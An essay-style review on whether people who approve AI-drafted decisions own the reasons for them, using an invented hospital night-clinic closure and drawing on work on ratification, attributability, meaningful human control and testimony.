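# Human ownership of the reasons for AI-assisted decisions, and the separation of machine synthesis from human authorisation

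## The stages of a decision made with AI help

Organisations now use artificial intelligence to prepare decisions that people then approve. A system built on a large language model can read and condense the evidence on a question, compare the options, recommend one and draft the reasons for it. A manager, committee or board reads the result and approves or rejects it. A person is still formally in charge, but she may not own the reasons, in the sense of understanding them and being able to defend them when someone objects. Writers have not agreed on a term for this issue. Cristofaro et al. (2026), who study knowledge management in smaller firms, call it "human justificatory ownership"; others speak of authorship, judgment ownership, or a gap between forming a judgement and authorising it.

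In an invented case, the board of a non-profit hospital must decide whether to close its night clinic. The evidence is 900 pages of attendance records, staff rosters, accounts, ambulance logs, letters from family doctors and replies to a public consultation. No board member will read all of it. An AI system has condensed it into a six-page summary that recommends closure. The summary comes with a draft statement of reasons, which the hospital will publish in the board's name if the board votes to close the clinic.

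### Seven stages

A decision made with AI help has roughly seven stages. The stages overlap, and people sometimes return to an earlier one, as when a board sends a proposal back for more evidence. But each stage is a different job, and in a large organisation different people usually do each one.

| Stage | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Framing the question | The board or chief executive says what is up for decision and what matters in it | The same people do, though whoever writes the instructions to the system also shapes the question, and the system fills in whatever they left open |
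| Gathering evidence | Analysts, clinicians and finance staff collect it | Staff supply the files; the system searches them and selects from them |
| Summarising | An analyst writes a briefing | The system writes it; an analyst may edit it |
| Recommending | A manager proposes an option and argues for it | The system ranks the options and drafts the argument; a manager passes it on, with or without changes |
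| Authorising | The board votes | The board votes |
| Carrying out | Managers and staff close the clinic or keep it running | They still do, perhaps with AI help on letters and rosters |
| Monitoring | Managers, auditors and the board check the results | They still do, often from reports that an AI system has drafted |

Only the authorising row is the same in both columns. The three rows above it differ most, and together they cover *synthesis*, which is the gathering, selecting, summarising and comparing of evidence and options, up to and including a recommendation. *Authorisation* is the act by which someone entitled to do so commits an organisation to a course of action, and the *authoriser* is the person or body that performs it. In the clinic case, the AI system did nearly all of the synthesis, and the board is the authoriser.

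Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, makes much the same distinction. He describes forming a judgement as working out what is happening, what matters and what to do about it, and says many people and systems can share that work. A decision, in his account, is the selection or authorisation that commits the organisation to act. He adds that authorisation can come long before the case it governs. If the hospital lets software book appointments, no executive approves each booking. The authorisation happened when somebody approved the rules, the thresholds and the software's permissions.

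The *evaluative frame* of a decision is the set of goals, criteria and standards that determine what counts as a good option before anyone compares the options. If the six-page summary ranks the clinic's options by cost per patient seen, closure will probably rank first, because few people come at night. If it ranks them by how far a parent must travel with a wheezing child at three in the morning, the order may reverse, even though every figure in both rankings could be correct. If the board never specified the criterion, it came from someone or something else.

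Walton (2026) bases the argument of *The Decision No One Authored* on a hypothetical firm that trains a system on its own hiring records to predict who will be a "high performer" and produce a ranked shortlist. The recruiter can override the ranking at any time, and the firm can name the person who signed off on each candidate. But the system's definition of merit came from data she never examined, and by the time she received the shortlist, the question of what makes a good hire seemed settled. Walton grants that she had control but doubts that she exercised judgment. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and its thought experiment shows that a person can have control without exercising judgment, but not how often this happens.

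Designers of decision systems tend to make people responsible for framing the decision. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy (2026)* proposes a seven-stage procedure in which the human brings domain knowledge, clears up ambiguities, oversees the ethics and sets the standards for evaluation, while the AI system detects the ambiguities, forms clarifying questions and generates responses at scale. In accounts of actual use, the division is less clear. The uses that *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI? (2025)* collected from practitioners include legal drafting from evidence and precedents that the decision-maker supplies and then checks, which largely follows this division. They also include reading a summary to get a general understanding of an unfamiliar topic. A reader new to a topic has little to check the summary against, and she may well get her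 sense of what matters in the topic from it.

### Two older divisions

The idea of splitting a decision into parts and asking who does each is much older than language models. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) sorted automation by the kind of work it takes over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. Designers can automate each to a different level, from low to high. At the clinic, acquiring and analysing information are highly automated. Selecting a decision is moderately automated, since the system picks an option but cannot adopt it, and carrying out the action involves almost no automation. The researchers also warned that automation changes human activity as well as replacing some of it. The clinic's board members, for example, used to weigh evidence with help,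 and now they mostly assess a summary.

The economists Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, divided the decision process into a different set of four stages: initiation (generating proposals), ratification (choosing which proposals to implement), implementation (executing them) and monitoring (measuring how the people involved performed, and rewarding them accordingly). They grouped initiation and implementation, which usually fall to the same people, as decision management, and ratification and monitoring as decision control. Their scheme has no separate stage for synthesis, which falls under initiation. This mattered little in 1983, because whoever made a proposal had generally also assembled the case for it.

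### Why firms separated proposing from ratifying

Fama and Jensen argue that large organisations separate approving and monitoring a project from proposing and running it because of who bears the risk. The managers who propose and run projects own only a small share of the company, so shareholders bear most of the loss if a project fails. A manager may therefore push for a project that helps his career but does nothing for the owners, and preventing this by contract would be expensive. The organisation instead gives somebody else the power to approve the project and check on it afterwards. Under this separation, no individual has exclusive rights both to manage and to control the same decision, though a person can still propose one decision and ratify another.

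Risk explains why someone other than the proposer should ratify a decision. The two economists used knowledge to explain why the ratifiers don't also make the proposals. Much of what bears on a decision is what they call specific information, meaning detail that is hard to pass from one person to another. The head nurse knows which night shifts go badly and why, but she could not get all of it into a memo. It is easier to let people with such knowledge make the proposals than to transfer what they know to the people at the top, who then only have to approve or reject them.

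When only one or two people hold the relevant knowledge, the argument favours combining the two functions. The owner of a small shop proposes, approves, carries out and monitors decisions, and since she also bears the losses, nobody else needs protecting from her. A small charity may be simple enough to run the same way, but its managers do not bear the gains and losses of what they decide, so Fama and Jensen expected even small non-profits to separate the functions. They expected some form of board at the top, with the power to hire, fire and pay senior managers and to ratify and monitor important decisions, and the night clinic has a board for this reason.

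Accountants reached the same principle for routine tasks. The auditing guidance that the two economists cite recommends that whoever sends out the bills have no part in receiving or recording the payments.

The same devices appear in corporations, large law and accounting partnerships, mutual funds and universities, which otherwise have little in common. This is decent evidence that the arrangement survives competition, but weaker evidence that boards ratify decisions well. Under the theory, a board can do so only if it draws on several sources at once and the organisation protects the people who provide information. Each top manager has to report on his own initiatives and those of his colleagues, and lower-level managers have to report on the top managers.

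An AI summary belongs to the initiation stage of this scheme, and ratification stays where it was. The board may, however, hear from fewer sources. The clinic's board could once have heard the finance director and the head nurse disagree. Now it has one document, which at best mentions the disagreement in a sentence. The older theory dealt chiefly with the risk of what an agent might do out of sight. Cristofaro et al. argue that with generative AI the risk comes increasingly from the transformation of knowledge that the person in charge cannot see, and not from hidden action alone. An AI summariser has no career interests, which removes one of the classic reasons for distrusting a proposer, but a board may still be unable to tell how the 900 pages were reduced to six.

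### What generative AI changes

Hill acknowledges that boards were approving papers they had not written long before AI, and that analysts, professional advisers and information systems have all helped to separate the people who work out a judgement from the people who authorise it. In his account, AI can change the volume and speed of contributions, how easily people can recombine them, and how easily they can produce explanations that look complete.

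The last item on that list probably matters most. Older decision aids typically returned a score, a forecast or an alarm. If a model predicted that night attendance would fall by a fifth, somebody at the hospital still had to explain why that was a reason to close the clinic, and might find while writing the explanation that the reason was weak. A generative system delivers the answer and the justification together in polished prose, so the hospital can skip the stage at which a person had to make the argument work. Walton claims that people are tempted to accept the framing of such finished-looking output wholesale, and that the temptation grows as the systems improve, because a good record makes it rational to defer to them. This implies that better summaries would not solve the problem, though the claim rests on argument rather than measurement.

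Staff can quickly get summaries from several AI systems. If three systems all recommend closure, the board may feel that it has heard three advisers. Hill points out that different systems may reuse the same data or inherit the same framing, in which case their agreement adds little. Organisational routine can raise the standing of the output further. In *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) suggest, as a matter for investigation, that machine-generated outputs can acquire authority through delegation and organisational rules, whether or not the system understands its role. A hospital rule that every board paper must open with the AI summary would be a small example.

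The amount of text a machine wrote is a poor measure of its part in a decision, as Ye (2026) explains in a short position paper, *When No One Owns the Judgment*. The system may have shaped the angle and criteria of a text that a person wrote entirely, or written nearly all of a text while carrying out a plan the person had already formed. Ye proposes recording the system's role instead: editing language, explaining, suggesting alternatives, planning the work, verifying a claim, or recommending a decision. The clinic's summary involved at least three of these roles, but a disclosure line reading "prepared with AI assistance" would apply equally to a document in which the system had only corrected a comma.

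*Atria Dawn (2026)*, a paper on AI agents, reports on project decisions by people who used AI heavily, and records separately who proposed an option and who selected it. For methods and parameters, the most common pattern was for the AI to propose and a human to select (55.4% of decisions). Humans made the final choice in 85.5% of all decisions about methods and parameters, 93.4% of those about goals or scope, and 81.9% of those about acceptance criteria, the tests that finished work must pass. This share was lowest for acceptance criteria, which are the closest of the three to an evaluative frame.

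In the same paper, people said they could not have done their part of the work without AI for 151 of 455 completed tasks (33.2%), but a human had still selected the goal in 144 of those 151. *Atria Dawn* takes this as a sign that heavy reliance on AI does not go with handing over the final decision. That seems right, but the attributions record only who made the choice, and a person who could not have done a task unaided may also struggle to tell whether the options in front of her were the right ones.

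### Two questions about the night clinic

Suppose the board votes to close the clinic and publishes the statement of reasons. At a public meeting, a night nurse asks a member who voted for closure why the board gave so little weight to patients without cars. The member owns the reasons if she can explain how travel entered the comparison, why she finds the answer good enough and what would change her mind. It then hardly matters that a machine wrote the first draft. If she can only read out the relevant paragraph, the published reasons may not belong to anyone at the hospital. Responsibility comes in several kinds, and she could be blamed for the closure in either case.

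Economists distinguish the formal right to decide from effective control over what happens. The board had the formal right, and the minutes will show that it made the decision. But if its members would have voted for whatever the six-page summary recommended, the board may have lacked effective control.

The two questions can have different answers. A board that rejects the recommendation on a hunch has certainly decided, but may have no reasons it could defend to the nurse. Another board might read widely, argue for two hours and choose carefully among the three options on page six. Its members could defend that choice, but they never considered a fourth option, opening only at weekends, because they didn't know that dozens of consultation replies had asked for it.

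## What it means to own the justification of a decision

The board member who faced the night nurse voted to close the clinic, is named in the minutes, and may lose her seat over the closure. She could still lack *justificatory ownership*, which means holding the reasons for the closure as her own. To hold them this way, she must have access to the grounds of the decision, understand how those grounds support it, endorse the reasons, and be able to defend or revise them when somebody objects.

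### Four conditions

A member has access to the grounds if she can reach the evidence and criteria behind the summary when she wants them, even if she doesn't read all 900 pages. Suppose the summary puts the average extra journey to the next hospital at eleven minutes. She has access if she can open the ambulance logs behind that figure or ring the analyst who supplied them. If she can get only the six-page summary, she doesn't have access, however carefully she reads it. A member who can look up every attendance figure but cannot find out that the system ranked the options by cost per patient has only part of what she needs.

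Understanding means seeing how the grounds lead to the conclusion, and what would have led to a different one. A member who understands the case for closure knows that it depends on how few people come at night, and that the ranking might reverse if travel counted for more. Fluent prose makes understanding easy to misjudge. Kuhn, Gerjets and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Augmented Inquiry and Regulation in Hybrid Systems*, describe a student who has a language model draft the argument of a review article, improves the phrasing, and later struggles to explain its core. They suggest that a fluent explanation takes little effort to read and that readers mistake this ease for understanding. The board member might likewise feel no doubt until the nurse asks for an explanation.

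The same paper, which is theoretical, separates *output ownership* from *generative ownership*. People have output ownership when they get the credit for a result, even if a machine did most of the reasoning. Generative ownership requires them to have taken an active part in building and evaluating that reasoning. The clinic's board gets output ownership of the statement of reasons as soon as the hospital publishes it in the board's name. Board members can also have generative ownership of an AI-drafted statement without writing it themselves, because Kuhn and colleagues compare this kind of ownership to reviewing a journal article. A careless reviewer only checks that the manuscript looks plausible, while an engaged one reconstructs the argument, finds the gaps and proposes alternatives.

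Some evidence suggests that this difference matters. In randomised experiments by Liu and others, cited by Kuhn and colleagues, people who had worked with AI help did worse once they lost it. Among those with access, the 61% who mainly asked for direct solutions fell below their own earlier unaided scores, while the 27% who asked for hints and clarification improved on theirs. The second comparison is weaker evidence than the first because people chose for themselves how to use the system. Solving problems alone is also a different task from defending a hospital closure in public.

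A board member can understand the published reasons for a decision without endorsing them, in which case they are not her reasons. She might explain perfectly how cost per patient produced the ranking, but think that measure a poor way to judge a hospital and vote for closure because the chair wanted a unanimous board.

Suppose the nurse says that the attendance records leave out everyone who telephoned at night and was told to wait until morning. A member who can defend and revise her reasons can say whether this matters. If it does, she stops relying on the attendance figure and says so, though reversing the closure may take another vote. A member who has memorised the statement can answer only the objections that the draft already covers.

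### Causing, signing, controlling, paying and feeling

People can cause a decision without owning any reasons for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* separates causal from moral responsibility with the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion she had no reason to expect. At the hospital, a clerk who uploaded the wrong year's rosters may have caused the outcome of the vote. A member who voted with a large majority made no difference to the result but may still own the reasons completely. Observers also seem to consider more than causation. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, which concerns judgments about an AI-assisted legal decision, lists authority, foreseeable consequences, duties and opportunities to prevent error among the things that may affect whom people hold responsible.

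A signature is still weaker evidence of ownership, since the chair signs the closure notice even if she voted against it. The board also controls the AI system in that it can reject any recommendation, but this power does not give anyone a reason to accept one. A court may hold the hospital liable and order it to pay compensation whether or not any board member could explain the decision. *Owning Decisions* (Zeiser, 2024) gives a more ordinary example, in which a manager takes the blame for her employee's decision.

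The feeling that a decision is one's own is probably the easiest of these relations to confuse with owning the reasons for it. Psychologists call this feeling *psychological ownership*, which *Vibe Interventions* (2026) defines as the subjective experience that an outcome is "mine". It can arise when people believe they control something, know it well or invest themselves in it. The paper also cites findings that people may claim authorship of AI-generated text without feeling that it is theirs, and that the feeling was stronger when they had more influence over the text, but not when the output was personalised.

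People can feel in control of a decision without feeling that the work is their own. In *ChatGPT, what am I missing? (2026)*, participants spent 15 minutes preparing a professional task from a case file. They reported about the same agency over their decisions with or without AI support. AI improved the quality of the preparation, but everyone who had it felt less ownership of the result than those who read the file without it.

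In a survey for *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026), 42% of respondents were sure they could have done their high-ownership task without AI, against 63% for their low-ownership task. So people can feel that work is theirs even when they doubt they could have done it alone. One respondent described the opposite: "I was in the loop, but I wasn't in charge." The paper also connects ownership with comprehension, citing work in which people who did not understand what they had produced felt little responsibility for defending it.

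A rating of felt ownership does not measure whether anyone could answer the nurse. A member who spent an evening rewording the instructions to the system may feel the summary is hers and still be unable to explain it, while another who dislikes the whole document may have checked every line.

### Three kinds of responsibility

Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, argues that a full theory of moral responsibility needs three distinct conceptions of it. A decision is *attributable* to a person when it expresses her own values or judgment, so that others can credit it to her. She is *answerable* for it when others can properly demand her reasons. *Accountability*, as scholars of public administration tend to use the word, is an obligation to explain one's conduct to a body that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Philosophers who use the same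 three terms put more weight on blame and sanctions.

According to a review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* of Shoemaker's later book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, attributability assesses a person's character, answerability assesses their judgment, and accountability assesses their regard for others. Someone can therefore be responsible in one of these senses but not another.

Suppose one member has argued for years that small hospitals should spend their money where most of the patients are. The closure is attributable to her because it expresses her values. Every member who voted for it is answerable, including the one who only skimmed the summary, because the nurse is entitled to ask any of them why. The board is accountable if a regulator can summon and censure it, no matter who or what drafted the statement.

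Smith (2012) rejects this division in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a reply to Shoemaker that defends a unified account. Zeiser summarises her view as saying that answerability is really the only kind of responsibility. This disagreement matters less at the public meeting than in moral theory, since the nurse is entitled to ask for reasons on either view. To reply, the member needs justificatory ownership. Zeiser uses "answerability" for the ability to explain and justify, which is closer to being able to defend one's reasons than to the nurse's right to ask for them.

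### Value-judgments hidden in the tool

Zeiser's paper in *Science and Engineering Ethics* is about a loss of attributability. His example is Susan, who recruits for a large company. When she reads applications herself, she weighs specialist skills against team spirit, cares about gender balance, and likes a good work ethic but is wary of workaholics. These judgments make the decision hers. Then, short of time, she starts using a system that ranks the applicants. She knows broadly how it works, but not how it weighs experience against education or how a commitment to diversity counts.

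Zeiser says an *attributability gap* arises when a decision tool presupposes values that significantly influence the outcome and the person deciding has not endorsed those values as her own. He borrows a distinction between disagreeing with a system about the facts and disagreeing about which facts count as reasons, and he thinks the second is the more pressing problem for attributability. Susan's system could describe every applicant accurately and still evaluate them in a way she would reject. Similarly, the clinic's summary could contain no false statements and still rank the options by a criterion that most of the board dislikes.

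One remedy is to show the decision-maker the values built into the tool so that she can endorse or reject them. If her values merely happen to match the tool's, the decision still doesn't express her agency, because she has no insight into the tool's values. Technical explanations help only partly. A heat map can show which part of a medical image influenced a classification, but a doctor still has to judge whether that part was a reasonable basis for it. Zeiser was writing mainly about predictive systems. A language model can describe its criteria in plain sentences, but this may not solve the problem, because the description may be an explanation invented afterwards.

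Insight alone won't help a decider who disagrees with the values, so Zeiser next suggests letting her adjust the tool. He prefers systems that let users state or select what they value over systems that predict it from their data. For instance, before anyone runs the comparison, the clinic's board could decide how much a long journey should count.

The remaining option is to have the tool describe without recommending. If a system classifies a mole as potentially cancerous, the doctor and patient still choose between removing it, watching it and leaving it alone. But Zeiser argues that descriptions also involve values, because designers choose what to measure, how to sample it and what standard of fairness to apply. A summary of the clinic's records with no recommendation would still have to count either the patients staff saw or the patients who tried to come, and that choice could decide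 the vote.

Zeiser concedes that everyone relies on other people's value-judgments, for example when using scientific studies or testimony. He thinks machine learning may be worse because its designers often make these choices by intuition, without recording any method. That contrast seems weak, because a finance director also decides by intuition what to leave out of a briefing, although the board can ask her about it. Zeiser's more modest conclusion is easier to accept. He argues that attributability comes in degrees, and that how much a decision needs depends on how important individual judgment is to it.

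### The judgment that nobody made

Walton also starts with hiring, using the example of a recruiter who can override a ranking but never judged what "high performer" should mean. His preprint sets a stricter standard than Zeiser's. He calls this standard *authorship*. It requires someone to exercise answerable judgment at five junctures, and has little to do with who wrote the words. He contrasts the recruiter with a physician who uses AI to draft her consultation notes. (Walton discloses that he founded a company that builds AI systems for small businesses.)

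| Juncture | What someone must judge | The physician's note | The recruiter's shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends | What the system is for | An accurate record that serves the patient's care | Nobody asked whether "high performer" was the right thing to predict |
| Standards | What counts as a good output, by criteria from outside the model | Her profession's norms of accuracy and completeness | A definition of merit absorbed from old hiring records |
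| Verification | What needs checking, and against what | She compares the draft with what happened in the room | She treats the ranking as evidence |
| Acceptance | Whether this output should become an action | Nothing enters the record until she signs | She ratifies the ranking |
| Final form | Whether to stand behind the result | The note goes out under her name and she answers for it | The firm can name her, but she never judged the frame |

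Walton holds that each juncture is necessary, so careful checking can't make up for a failure to examine the decision's purpose. Whoever sets up the system can settle its ends and standards once, but verification, acceptance and final form recur with every decision. Acceptance is perhaps the easiest to remove by design. Walton's example is the setting developers call "YOLO mode", which lets a coding agent run commands and write files without asking anyone to confirm.

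Walton argues that the physician is in a better position than the recruiter, even though she did not invent her profession's standards, because she adopted them. The profession examined its standards and maintains them, and she took them on as her own by entering a practice that holds her to them. The hiring firm bought a product that contained a definition of merit, but buying it was not a judgment that the definition suited the job.

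### Where the two accounts part

Zeiser and Walton agree about more of the argument than Walton's criticism suggests. Taken premise by premise, it runs as follows.

1. A tool that ranks people or options presupposes value-judgments. Both accept this.
2. The power to override the tool does not turn those value-judgments into the user's own. Both accept this too.
3. They differ over what is missing. For Zeiser, the decision fails to express the decider's values, and her ability to justify it would be the assurance that it does express them. Walton replies that many people may have a traceable connection to the decision when none of them made the judgment on which it turns, so he locates the gap in answerability.
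4. They differ over the repair. Zeiser wants the decider to have insight into the tool's values and to be able to endorse them. Walton wants somebody to have actually confronted the choice of values, recognised it as a choice and made it. He regards a readiness to defend a frame that one never set as a sign of having inherited it.
5. They differ over who has to act. Zeiser looks to the person deciding. Walton allows someone further upstream to have set the frame, as the medical profession did, provided that the people who use it adopt it.

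Most of the dispute depends on the fourth premise, which is where Walton reads Zeiser rather narrowly. Zeiser describes the repair as making people *able* to endorse the values, but defines the gap by values they *haven't* endorsed, and endorsing is an act. If Susan must look at the tool's values and accept them, she does something very like what Walton calls adoption. The two accounts clearly differ only when someone could have endorsed the frame but never did.

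### Three test cases

Walton describes a system that sorts customer-support tickets by predicting which complaints will escalate, using an undisputed definition of escalation. An operator handles the tickets in that order. If being able to endorse the ordering is enough to own it, she owns it, because she understands it and would approve of it if asked. If she must have exercised judgment, she doesn't own it, because she never judged the ordering for herself or decided how reliable a prediction must be before she acts on it.

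A frame can go undisputed because nobody has examined it, which is a problem for the capacity view. Sorting tickets by likely escalation, for example, probably favours customers who complain loudly over customers with serious problems who wait politely. A manager who had once asked what the queue was for might have noticed this, but an operator who merely would have approved of the queue if asked might have missed it. The capacity view still has some appeal, because little seems to be at stake and an operator who examined the purpose of her queue every morning would get through fewer tickets. But the operator need not do this examination herself. A head of support could do it once and explain the result to the staff.

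Suppose the hospital board chooses its frame badly. Its members spend an evening on criteria, hear from parents who would have to drive for an hour, and still settle on cost per patient. On both accounts, the board owns its reasons, because its members endorsed the criterion after actually exercising their judgment. This seems right, and it shows that owning reasons is different from having good ones. The board's ownership also gives the nurse somebody to argue with. Under the fourth condition, that ownership would weaken only if the members could no longer revise the criterion in response to a good objection.

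Routine approval by an expert is the hardest case for the capacity view. Walton's physician passes both tests as long as she reads each draft, even if she reads fast. But suppose she signs the fortieth note of the day without reading it. She knows and endorses the standards, and would have spotted a wrong dose if she had looked. She has the capacity to endorse the values in the tool, but she has no grounds for asserting what this note says because, on Walton's account, she skipped verification. In fairness to Zeiser, his account concerns value-judgments, and hers are sound.

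Requiring judgment on every item would make most professional work impossible. People can instead judge a rule that covers many items. For example, a clinic's doctors might test a system that drafts notes for repeat prescriptions, decide what error rate they will tolerate, and allow the notes to go out after spot checks. The doctors would then own the reasons for the rule, and they could defend an individual note only by defending the rule.

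The cases support Walton's view of endorsement, though the decisive judgment may have happened earlier and elsewhere. Endorsement has to be something a person did. A prediction of what she would say if asked is a poor substitute, partly because she may find out what she thinks only when she considers the question. A public meeting can test a member's capacity to defend and revise the justification, but it cannot directly show whether anyone exercised judgment beforehand, since a quick-witted member may put together a convincing defence on the spot.

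Walton considers the objection that his standard is too demanding, since much of what institutions did before AI would also fail it. He accepts that it would, and says that with AI the failure takes less effort and is harder to see. This is plausible, but he doesn't measure either effect.

### Tracking and tracing

The leading proposal for keeping people responsible for what AI systems do is *meaningful human control*, which began in the debate over autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven gave it a philosophical basis in 2018, setting out two conditions that Walton and Zeiser both summarise. The *tracking condition* requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. The *tracing condition* requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to have an appropriate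 moral understanding of what it does. Zeiser adds that this person must be willing to take responsibility for how it performs.

If the hospital's board decided that patients without cars deserve priority, a system that met the tracking condition would produce a different ranking. The tracing condition would be met if, for example, the analyst who configured the system understood how it treats letters from family doctors and why that matters to patients.

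Walton claims that the recruiter's system can meet both conditions without solving the problem. The system follows the firm's stated reasons, people at the firm understand it, and the recruiter can overrule it. But both conditions concern how the system behaves within an evaluative frame, and neither requires anyone to have decided that the frame was the right one.

A defender of meaningful human control can fairly reply that the tracking condition refers to the relevant *moral* reasons, and that a biased definition of merit is not one of them. A system that ranks applicants by such a definition therefore fails this condition, so the defender can condemn it using the existing theory, without the idea of authorship.

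Walton grants this reading but answers that a frame can be right although nobody judged it, as in the support-ticket queue, or wrong although somebody did. He illustrates the second possibility with a case from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, in which a commander deploys an autonomous weapon knowing that it cannot obey the laws of war. They say the case satisfies both tracking and tracing, although the attack is unlawful. Walton concludes that meeting these conditions is different from judging the frame.

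The ideas differ, but the defender can still ask what is lost when a system tracks the right reasons and nobody chose them. An ambiguity in the word "reasons", which Zeiser takes from the philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp, helps answer this. Reasons can be the considerations that actually move a particular person, or those that really do count in favour of an action, whoever is acting. If the system has to track what really counts in favour of an action, the defender's reply deals very well with bad frames, but the system could then be right by standards that no one at the firm holds or could explain. If it has to track what actually moves people, its decisions come closer to expressing their own values, but a biased firm could meet the requirement.

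Tracing may fill part of this gap, since a person with real moral understanding of the hiring system should know why "high performer" is or isn't a defensible target. Walton responds that understanding a frame falls short of having set it. This returns the argument to the difference between having a capacity and exercising it. If tracing requires someone who has examined and accepted the target, little of Walton's criticism remains.

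Cao (2026), in *What Makes Creation Human?*, finds a different limit in the tracking condition. In creative work with generative AI, people often form, revise and drop reasons as they go. A system that accurately predicts what someone used to like may therefore fail to respond to what they now have reason to do. Cao proposes that people's reasons must be able to develop during the work and must affect where it goes, and that people must reflect on those reasons and be able to reject the system's direction and choose another. Picking the final version is not enough, because they may only have picked from what the system offered.

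The point about works of art applies fairly easily to board decisions. A member might begin with a concern about money, read forty letters from family doctors, and come to care more about travel. If she reads only the six pages, she may never form that reason, and a system that accurately tracks her original concern will keep ranking closure as the best option.

### Is there a responsibility gap at all?

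Andreas Matthias used the term *responsibility gap* in 2004 for cases in which a learning system causes harm and nobody had enough knowledge or control to be fairly held responsible. Some philosophers doubt that such gaps exist. Walton reports that Daniel Tigard denies them outright, arguing that our practices of holding people responsible are flexible enough to cope with new technology. Walton also reports Peter Königs's argument that proponents of responsibility gaps haven't specified the circumstances in which they would arise and have overstated the harm they would do.

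Some of the disagreement may come from different uses of the word "responsibility". According to *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, some contributors to the debate are asking whether an AI system could deserve punishment, while others are asking about an obligation to explain and justify what happened. A philosopher could deny that there is a responsibility gap in one sense and accept that there is one in the other.

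The night clinic seems to support the sceptics. The board voted to close it and the minutes name the members, so it is easy to find someone to hold responsible. The hiring firm can also name its recruiter. Walton agrees that responsibility has not passed to the machine and that his case has plenty of people to hold responsible, though he thinks people tend to blame the wrong one. But he replies that finding someone to hold responsible does not show that anyone judged the frame.

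Tigard and Königs could both accept that reply and still see no need for the word "gap". They might say that the firm was negligent when it bought a definition of merit without examining it, and that negligent firms can be criticised in the ordinary way. This is probably the better description. But it still means that somebody at the firm ought to have made the judgment and didn't. If a rejected applicant asks what the firm means by a high performer, nobody there will have thought about it.

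## Relying on an adviser that cannot answer for its advice

The clinic's board members take most of their facts on trust. None of them has timed an ambulance, so when the finance director used to brief them, they would have believed him if he said the next hospital was eleven minutes further away. Few people would conclude that the board didn't own its reasons. The board now gets the same figure from an AI summary, and whether this matters depends on what the finance director supplied besides the figure.

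### Passing the buck to a speaker

When somebody believes a claim because another person told her so, philosophers call the source of her belief *testimony*. Boyd (2022), in *Testimonial Epistemic Rights in Online Spaces*, imagines a speaker who mistakenly reports that the Blue Jays won last night's baseball game. A hearer who believes him gains the right to blame him for her mistake and, if she has repeated the claim and somebody disputes it, the right to refer the objection back to him. Philosophers call this referral *passing the epistemic buck*.

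People don't gain these rights when they rely on what they see, remember or work out for themselves. If an artist installs holograms of cherry blossom in a park and a visitor mistakes them for real blossom, she can blame the artist for tricking her, but not for doing a poor job of finding something out on her behalf.

Philosophers disagree about where the rights come from. According to Boyd, Sanford Goldberg argued in 2006 that they come from relying on a rational being, whom the hearer can expect to have been epistemically responsible. An instrument also provides information, but nobody can hold it to the demands of rationality. Other philosophers derive the rights from the norms of assertion, such as a norm that people should assert only what they know. Boyd notes that, on this view, an instrument could in principle testify, because the norms apply to the act of asserting regardless of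 who or what performs it.

A third view derives the rights from a commitment the speaker makes to the hearer. Hinchman describes Benjamin McMyler's version in *Testimony, Trust, and Authority*, a review of McMyler's 2011 book of the same name. The speaker takes on responsibility for the claim, the hearer acknowledges this, and the hearer may then defer challenges to the speaker. In *The epistemic significance of address*, McMyler (2013) limits this right to people the speaker addressed. The finance director wrote his briefings for this board, so its members can send the night nurse to him with her objections, but a trustee of another hospital who found a briefing on a train could not.

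Boyd points out that it is not always right to pass the buck, even for someone with an epistemic right to do so. A member who answered every question at the public meeting with "ask the finance director" might be within her epistemic rights and still treat the nurse badly.

It is less clear that a speaker's commitment makes his claim more likely to be true. Reductionists think that testimony is ordinary evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes one version, global reductionism, in which a hearer infers that a report is probably true because most of what people say turns out to be true. Baker and Clark (2017), in *Epistemic buck-passing and the interpersonal view of testimony*, report that Goldberg used buck-passing to argue that even a reductionist can regard testimonial knowledge as unique. They reply by distinguishing a weaker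 notion of buck-passing from a stronger one, which they use to defend anti-reductionism.

Near the end of his book, McMyler adds that the speaker must also be competent and reliable. Hinchman objects that it then seems to be only the speaker's reliability, and not his taking responsibility for the claim, that makes the claim likely to be true.

This is a serious problem for McMyler's theory of knowledge, but it helps to separate two things the finance director gave the board: evidence as reliable as he was, and a person who would respond to objections to the figure. An AI system might provide better evidence than he did without providing anyone to respond to objections.

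### An argument about AI advisers

The debate on testimony suggests an argument about decisions that rest on an AI system's output.

1. To own the justification of a decision, a person must be able to meet challenges to it.
2. If she relied on a speaker who vouched for a claim, she can refer challenges to that claim to the speaker.
3. An AI system cannot vouch for a claim, so she cannot refer challenges to it in the same way.
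4. Challenges to the system's claims therefore stay with her, unless a person or an institution vouches for the system.

The conclusion is fairly modest. It doesn't imply that relying on AI is unreasonable, only that somebody has to be ready for the objections.

### Which challenges a person can hand on

Nobody can personally answer every challenge to the reasons for a hospital closure, so a member who owns those reasons has to answer some challenges herself and know where to send the rest. The member can refer the nurse to the ambulance service if she asks how the eleven minutes were measured. But referring the nurse to someone else looks like evasion when she asks why eleven more minutes with a sick child is acceptable.

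The philosopher Alison Hills gives a reason for treating these questions differently in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). In her example, Eleanor begins to wonder whether eating meat is wrong, but instead of thinking it through, she asks a reliable friend and accepts the answer. Hills allows that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but thinks she doesn't understand why. For Hills, *moral understanding* is the ability to follow an explanation of why an act is wrong, give the explanation in one's own words, draw the conclusion from the reasons, and do the same in similar cases where the reasons differ a little. Hills also argues that an action has moral worth only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right, so a correct belief alone is not enough.

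A member who thinks closure is right because the AI system has a good record is in Eleanor's position. The member can repeat the conclusion and even the reasons, but if the bus company withdraws its evening service next spring, she won't know whether the case for closure still holds.

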